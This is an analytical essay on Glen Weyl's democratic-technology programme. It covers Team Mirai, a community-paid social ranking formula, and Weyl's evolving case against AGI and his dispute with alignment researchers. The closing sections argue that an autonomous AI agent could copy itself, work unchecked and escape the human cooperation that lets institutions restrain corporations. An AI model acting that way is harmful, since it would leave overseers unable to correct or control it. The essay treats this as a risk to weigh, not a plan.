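RadicalxChange's most striking claim for the book's influence is that it "inspired Team Mirai", a Japanese party that won eleven parliamentary seats in 2026. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) confirms that the party won 11 of the 465 lower house seats, all from proportional representation, and had none before. Asia Times puts its vote at 3.97 million, or 6.9%.

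The party's founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, first ran for office in the Tokyo governor's election of July 2024. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts that he won more than 150,000 votes without a party behind him. He used AI to collect and summarize what large numbers of citizens think, a practice called "broad listening", and revised his platform in response.

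Several people close to the book connect it with that campaign. In *Presentation Script*, Nishio introduces himself as a member of Anno's team and the leader of the book's Japanese translation. Tang recalls that Anno read the book and decided to act on it. In another account, Tang says Anno decided to run after the two talked by video. Tang has also described the party's program as "essentially the book's platform".

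More distant reports support a looser connection. The article *Debugging democracy* describes Anno as drawing inspiration from Tang. In an August 2026 interview with HuffPost Korea, Anno names two aims for his party: "digital democracy" and carrying out its manifesto, which includes lower social insurance contributions, help for parents and investment in AI. He mentions neither Tang nor the book. Broad listening is not original to the book either, since Weyl and colleagues credit the term to the researcher Andrew Trask.

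The book and the people around it probably shaped Anno's first campaign and the methods his party still uses. It is much less clear that they explain why he founded a party in 2025 or why nearly four million people voted for it.

Team Mirai runs a website where citizens can comment on bills before parliament, and Anno says members have used these comments to question the government. One person can currently submit many comments, which is the problem that *Decentralized Society* tried to solve. Anno plans to check identities with My Number, Japan's national identification system. Using a single official number is simpler than relying on a web of social ties, but it brings back the risk of surveillance that worried Weyl and Tang.

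### A social network that communities pay for

*Prosocial Media*, since retitled *Community by Design*, contains the program's most detailed design. Weyl and colleagues think social media companies use users' social ties to choose posts but hide those ties from the users. A user sees a post because an algorithm has placed her in some group, but she doesn't know who else is seeing it, and she may mistake her group's opinion for everyone's.

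The remedy is to create common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Weyl and colleagues give the example of people from around the world who all speak English but struggle in their own languages until they discover that the others speak it too. People need the same mutual awareness to organize a protest or run a company.

On the proposed platform, each user belongs to several overlapping communities, such as a city, a religion and an employer. Labels on each post show which communities it unites and which it divides. "Americans agree on this" would mark a bridging post, while "Americans are debating this" would mark a post that takes one side of an argument and link to the other side. A post might unite Republicans but divide Americans as a whole, and a Republican would see both labels.

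To rank posts, the platform first gives each post a score, *S*, in each of the reader's communities. The score is the community's interest in the post multiplied by the larger of two numbers: how well the post bridges the community's factions, and how well it represents one of them. The post's total weight in her feed is then

*W* = *λₚSₚ* + Σ *d꜀λ꜀S꜀*

where the sum covers all her communities. Here *d꜀* is her devotion to a community, which she can adjust, and *λ꜀* is the weight the community pays for. The first term is a personal version of the same thing, which rewards posts that speak to tensions between her own communities. Each post's share of her attention is its weight divided by the total for all posts.

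Suppose a reader is equally devoted to her city and her trade union (*d* = 0.5 for each), both communities have a *λ* of 1, and she pays for no weight of her own. One post scores 0.72 in the city and 0.10 in the union, so its weight is 0.41. Another scores 0.10 and 0.48, so its weight is 0.29. If these are the only two posts, the second gets 41% of her attention. If the union doubles its *λ*, that share rises to 54%.

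Communities would pay for each view of the posts they sponsor, or accept advertising instead. Weyl and colleagues think companies would pay to help their divisions understand one another, and suggest starting with LinkedIn and Teams, both Microsoft products. Churches and public broadcasters might pay to bring their members together.

The formula does less to ensure balance than the description suggests. Because it uses the larger of the two numbers, a post that perfectly represents one faction can rank as high as a post that unites everyone. The platform would also match each divisive post with posts from the other side, but the formula does not guarantee those posts equal attention. If one faction's posts attract more interest, they can crowd out the rest, leaving readers to follow the link to find the other view.

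Payment also lets a rich community buy more of its members' attention than a poor one can. Lalley and Weyl had removed this advantage of wealth from quadratic voting by replacing dollars with equal credits. A rich community still cannot reach non-members. Weyl and colleagues want the platform to support communities that cannot yet pay, but they don't say how much support that would take.

Nobody has tested the whole design in the field, and Weyl and colleagues call it "speculative and untested". The best evidence for one part of it comes from a separate experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), in which researchers changed the ranking of posts for consenting social media users and surveyed them over several months. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. Some of the alternative algorithms favored bridging posts, and one replaced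 political posts with bridging political posts. The researchers found a statistically significant reduction in polarization. That is encouraging for ranking posts by bridging, but the experiment did not test the labels, the overlapping communities or the payments.

### Who decides which groups count

All these designs require someone to decide how to group people, and that choice can change the result. If 10,000 farmers vote alike under a square-root rule, they get 100 votes as one group. If the organizers treat them as four regional groups of 2,500, each group gets 50 votes, for a total of 200.

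Weyl raised this objection himself in 2022. He worried that people with technical knowledge could design "apparently neutral" rules that favor their own interests. He hoped researchers would find a small number of rules that work well under many different assumptions, which would leave designers little room to manipulate the choice of formula. But the farmers' votes double even when the formula stays the same.

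Buterin's solution infers the groups from the votes. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which the system divides among the issues on which they agree. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, and all three vote yes on one issue. David and Eve vote no on it and agree on nothing else. The yes side would win an ordinary vote 3 to 2. Under the pairwise rule, the three yes pairs have spread their votes over many issues, so together they contribute only 11/12 of a vote to this one. David and Eve contribute a whole vote and win.

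Nobody has to draw up a list of groups, and a voter can hide her allegiances only by voting against her own wishes on other issues. But like CO-QF, the rule discounts independent agreement as heavily as collusion. Buterin also concedes that in the funding version, an attacker's gains can still grow with the square of the number of accounts they control.

In *Prosocial Media*, a community can take part only if the platform's software detects it and the platform accepts someone as its legitimate representative. The local government might represent a city, but a movement such as #MeToo has no obvious representative, so it would wait in a register until someone claimed it. Users can decline to join a community, and its members can vote out a representative if enough of them agree.

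These protections are real, but they apply only to communities the platform has already recognized. Lebanon's constitution also fixes which groups count, but citizens can read it and campaign to change it. Weyl and colleagues suggest that communities could eventually help govern the platform too, but this would still leave out any group its software had missed.

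## Weyl's case against organising AI around AGI

Weyl's distrust of rules that only their designers understand also led him to question the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He objects to the whole field aiming for a machine that works alone and outperforms people, not to language models or machine learning as such. Between 2019 and 2026 he kept that objection but changed his mind about what to do about it.

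### The quarrel over technocracy

In February 2019 Weyl appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and calculation to find the best ways of doing good. He said in the interview (Wiblin and Harris, *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*, 2019) that even the word "policy" sounded elitist and technocratic to him. He preferred Hannah Arendt's account of the American Revolution, in which colonists governed themselves locally long before they threw off the king. Weyl wanted reformers to build new institutions the same way and let the state recognize them later.

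Weyl set out the objection in full that August in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), which describes technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should run most of government, while the public judges only the results. Every formal model leaves something out, and experts tend to leave out what people like them never experience. For example, the economists who designed radio spectrum auctions assumed that bidders would not coordinate, and Weyl thinks well-connected bidders profited by coordinating. Ordinary people often notice such problems early, but experts accept their input only as votes, prices or clicks, while using papers and long conversations among themselves.

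Weyl's remedy is to make designs legible, so that outsiders can understand them well enough to criticize and rework them, even if that makes the designs less efficient. He included *Radical Markets* in his criticism. He also criticized the rationalist community, a movement that grew around a blog by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for its work on AI alignment. Alignment is the attempt to make powerful AI pursue goals that are good for people. Weyl argued that no small group can solve it if none can write down everything that matters to society. He said a democrat would prefer not to have a dictator, and compared alignment to asking how to make a "genius dictator" serve the public.

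The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist writer, replied in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He pointed out that experts had also imposed compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the interstate highways against popular resistance. He thought Weyl was using "technocracy" to cover several separate questions, such as whether a plan comes from above, whether a rule or a person decides, and whether planners consult the people affected. He also argued that some of Weyl's examples did not fit Weyl's own definition. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in city planning, and Oscar Niemeyer did not test his ideas on a trial village before building Brasília.

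Alexander defended formal rules as a protection against bias, arguing that a politician who draws electoral districts by hand can favor his party far more precisely than one who can only choose a formula. He cited research on diagnosing psychosis in which a formula beat doctors, and usually still beat them when they could consult it. He also noted that Weyl, a few months before Covid, had listed biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that preoccupied effective altruists.

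In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew the rationalists' views less well than he should have. He said that, as a mechanism designer, he had meant the essay partly as self-criticism, not as an attack on mechanisms. But he rejected two of the counterexamples, arguing that decades of community activism had led to desegregation and that Taiwan, which he thought had handled Covid best, had relied partly on Tang's more open methods.

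Alexander was right that "technocracy" covers too much to condemn as a whole. His criticism does not undermine Weyl's demand for legibility, since Alexander also values formal rules partly because people can inspect them. Weyl's own designs do not always meet this demand. The founder of Recon, for example, had to ask on a forum why the project had received so little matching money.

Alexander declined to discuss the section on AI, saying it would be kinder to pass over it. Weyl referred readers to an essay he had published on the subject and to a paper he was writing.

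### The people behind the machine

Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* for WIRED in 2020. The essay opens with the fear that China will win the AI race because it can collect data more freely than the West. Lanier and Weyl answer that the idea of autonomous AI hides the people whose data and work sustain it. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier had earlier given the example of translators whose work feeds translation software and enriches whoever runs the computers. He compared saying that they are "helping the AI" to telling laborers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite.

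*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, December 2021) attacks what it calls "actually existing AI", the program its writers saw at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook. The seven authors, who include Allen and the economist Daron Acemoglu, think the program's leaders want machines that beat people at human tasks and need no human help. If a machine counts as more intelligent the less help it gets, companies have a reason to put more money into it and involve fewer people. Their most extreme example is GPT-3, a language model with a staff of about 150, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI.

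Siddarth and colleagues' case is partly economic. New technology takes some tasks away from workers and creates others. In the United States these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Since then, automation has removed tasks faster than new ones have appeared. They cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. They acknowledge that most of this automation did not use current AI techniques, so the figures don't establish how AGI would affect wages.

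They consider human-level performance an especially poor target. A machine that does a $30 job for $29 saves one dollar and may put somebody out of work. Building machines to do what people do badly, or cannot do at all, adds much more value and displaces fewer workers. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at that task, and medical researchers can use the results.

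Siddarth and colleagues also think that intelligence works poorly in isolation. People solve hard problems by consulting others and building on what earlier generations learned, so a system should do better if it can draw on outside knowledge. They consider isolation dangerous too, because a system that pursues a measurable target without correction tends to sacrifice whatever the target leaves out. On this view, alignment researchers are trying to fix a problem that the pursuit of autonomy creates.

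They wanted funders to support many kinds of technology that complement people, such as Wikipedia, Taiwan's online consultations and Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. They valued work on AI ethics and safety but thought it could not fix the underlying program, any more than diversifying the aristocracy could have made Old Regime France just.

### From resisting AGI to preparing for it

In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, Weyl said that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He gave the example of postwar Japanese factories, where workers who learned how their task fitted into the whole process found ways to improve it. He argued that AI separated from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable,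 and useless because it plays no part in production.

Twelve days later he told an audience at Columbia that "we are the superintelligence" and should learn to be a better one, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute. He still doubted the technology. His abstract for the Harvard talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), mentions both the fear of artificial superintelligence and its "disappointing real-world performance".

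Weyl does not express that disappointment in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay he published in the magazine Noema in July 2026 with the sociologist James Evans and Chris White, who directs a Microsoft research lab. The three share much of the AI companies' alarm that the technology is advancing faster than society can adapt. They call for "reverse alignment", which means adapting institutions, laws and skills to AI as a complement to adapting AI to human values. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in courts, labor markets and democracies that are not ready for it.

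They expect three kinds of trouble if nothing changes. Companies may reorganize work faster than people can retrain. AI may produce text and code faster than anyone can check it. And governments may become much better at surveillance and enforcement while courts and legislatures stay slow. Today the effort of building a case limits how many people an official can pursue. If AI removes that limit, citizens will need comparable help, so they propose permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions and public legal models that anyone can use to contest them.

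Another proposal develops *Radical Markets*' idea of paying people for data. Weyl and colleagues argue that AI companies already measure what data is worth when they train a model, in response to critics who say nobody can tell what a given piece is worth. Companies decide how much of each source to include, which suggests how to divide the money. They also measure how much a model improves with more data, which suggests how much money there should be. Collective bodies like those that pay royalties to musicians could then distribute it, which would be more practical than negotiating with every writer. But the measurements show what data is worth to a company, and creators would still need the power to make companies pay.

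Weyl's published position has changed a lot since 2021. Siddarth and colleagues wanted to redirect research away from AGI then, but in the 2026 essay Weyl and his co-authors accept that much more capable AI is coming and say their aim "is not to temper enthusiasm" for it. In 2019 Weyl considered alignment misconceived. He and his co-authors now say that alignment researchers have "rightly" focused on AI's goals, but that this is only half the task. Some of the difference may reflect a change of co-authors, since a coalition of 23 people contributed to the new essay and neither Acemoglu nor Allen is among its three named authors, although Evans signed both texts.

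### Does AI still need people?

AI systems now do far more without help than they did when Siddarth and colleagues wrote. In the Noema essay, Weyl and colleagues describe an "explosion" of AI agents that carry out tasks for their users, especially in technical work. They also cite data Anthropic released in June 2026 on models that have begun to help build their successors. They write that in science, models generate hypotheses, run simulations and draft papers too fast for traditional peer review to keep up.

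Lanier and Weyl's claim that AI depends on human work still holds. The models learned from what people had written, and companies such as Scale AI pay workers around the world to help improve them. But a system can need people for its training and need much less from them afterwards.

The claim that autonomous AI is unproductive looks weaker. Siddarth and colleagues praised AlphaFold, a specialized program, and expected the pursuit of general systems to waste money. But the agents of 2026 run on general models, and if those models help build their successors, they are productive, at least for the companies that own them.

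More output is not always more useful. Weyl and colleagues complain that the volume of AI-written science makes important breakthroughs hard to find among minor recombinations of old work and "outright slop".

The economic version of the claim is stronger. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that automation raises productivity only if machines do a task significantly better or more cheaply than people. If the improvement is small, the cost of fitting the machines into a business can cancel the gain, even where automation is widespread. A machine's success at a task also doesn't show who receives the gains.

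The hope that people and AI will do best together needs more qualification than Weyl gives it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI without allowing for the overlap in their information, and so counts some evidence twice. When the AI is weak, the person does better alone. When the AI is moderately capable, the pair does best, and when it is more capable than that, the AI does best alone. If the double counting is bad enough, the pair never does best, however capable the AI is. The doctors in Alexander's example were in a similar position.

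The model covers people and machines judging the same question, so it does not rule out AI that gives people new things to do. But it means adding a person is not enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from decades of research on human error, and recommends designing the AI's help around known weaknesses in human judgment.

The need to check AI's work is a stronger reason to keep people involved. Programmers can run automatic tests on AI-written code, but no comparable test can certify a medical recommendation or a government decision. The 2026 essay's warning about unchecked output therefore applies to much of what AI does.

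### Who gains power

The Noema essay opens with the best recent evidence that AI concentrates power. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. People and businesses around the world depended on a decision by one government and one company, and that would still have been true if the models had been better at mathematics or coding.

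But the concentration of power need not come from autonomy, though Siddarth and colleagues suggest it does. Ownership and access matter more than how much human help a system needs. Facebook would be worthless without its users' posts, yet a single company controls it. An AI that depended on millions of human contributors could be just as centralized if one company owned the computers and set the rules. Conversely, a highly autonomous legal assistant could spread power if every citizen had one.

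Weyl works at Microsoft, a large AI developer and an early investor in OpenAI. His co-author White also works there, and Evans is a researcher at Google and a professor at Chicago. In 2021, Weyl and his co-authors still used Microsoft's investment as their worst example of centralization. The 2026 essay proposes that AI companies pay for data, which would cost Microsoft money, but it does not call on them to slow down or give up AGI. Independent authors might have gone further, although the essay's arguments do not depend on who employs its authors.

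### Is a corporation a superintelligence?

Calling corporations superintelligent does not settle whether a machine could be more dangerous than a corporation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered Weyl's point in *Superintelligence* (2014), a founding text of AI safety. He distinguished three kinds of superintelligence: a mind that thinks like a person but much faster, a mind far cleverer than any person, and a collective of many smaller minds that far outperforms anything existing today. He treated companies and nations as collective intelligences, and suggested that modern humanity might almost count as superintelligent by prehistoric standards. Weyl's examples are all of the collective kind, so they provide little evidence about the other two.

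A corporation is limited by the people it consists of. They take months to hire and train, and they sleep, argue, leak documents, and sometimes refuse orders or resign. An AI agent could copy all its skills onto another computer in minutes. The copies could work day and night, much faster than people and without a conscience that might lead one to report the others. Courts and regulators can restrain corporations partly because corporations act at human speed and need human cooperation.

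This is also the best answer to Weyl's comparison with a genius dictator. People can resist a dictator because he needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. An AI that could run its own operations would need far fewer of them, so the institutions Weyl relies on would have less power over it. If several companies are racing to build such systems, a society that doesn't want one may get one anyway. Alignment would then be necessary even if Weyl is right about everything else.

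Weyl and AI safety researchers agree more than the 2019 dispute suggests. He wrote that year that legibility was largely alien to alignment research, but researchers were already trying to work out what happens inside neural networks. Two years later, Siddarth and colleagues praised a proposal from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, that AI should stay uncertain about its goals and keep checking with people. This is a form of the feedback Weyl asks for.

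Weyl could reply that AI still runs in data centers that people can switch off, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. While that remains true, better laws and institutions can achieve much of what he wants from them. The Noema essay proposes that AI agents earn trust gradually, as people do, by starting with small exchanges and building up a record. That would restrain an agent that needs others' cooperation, but not one that can get what it wants without them.
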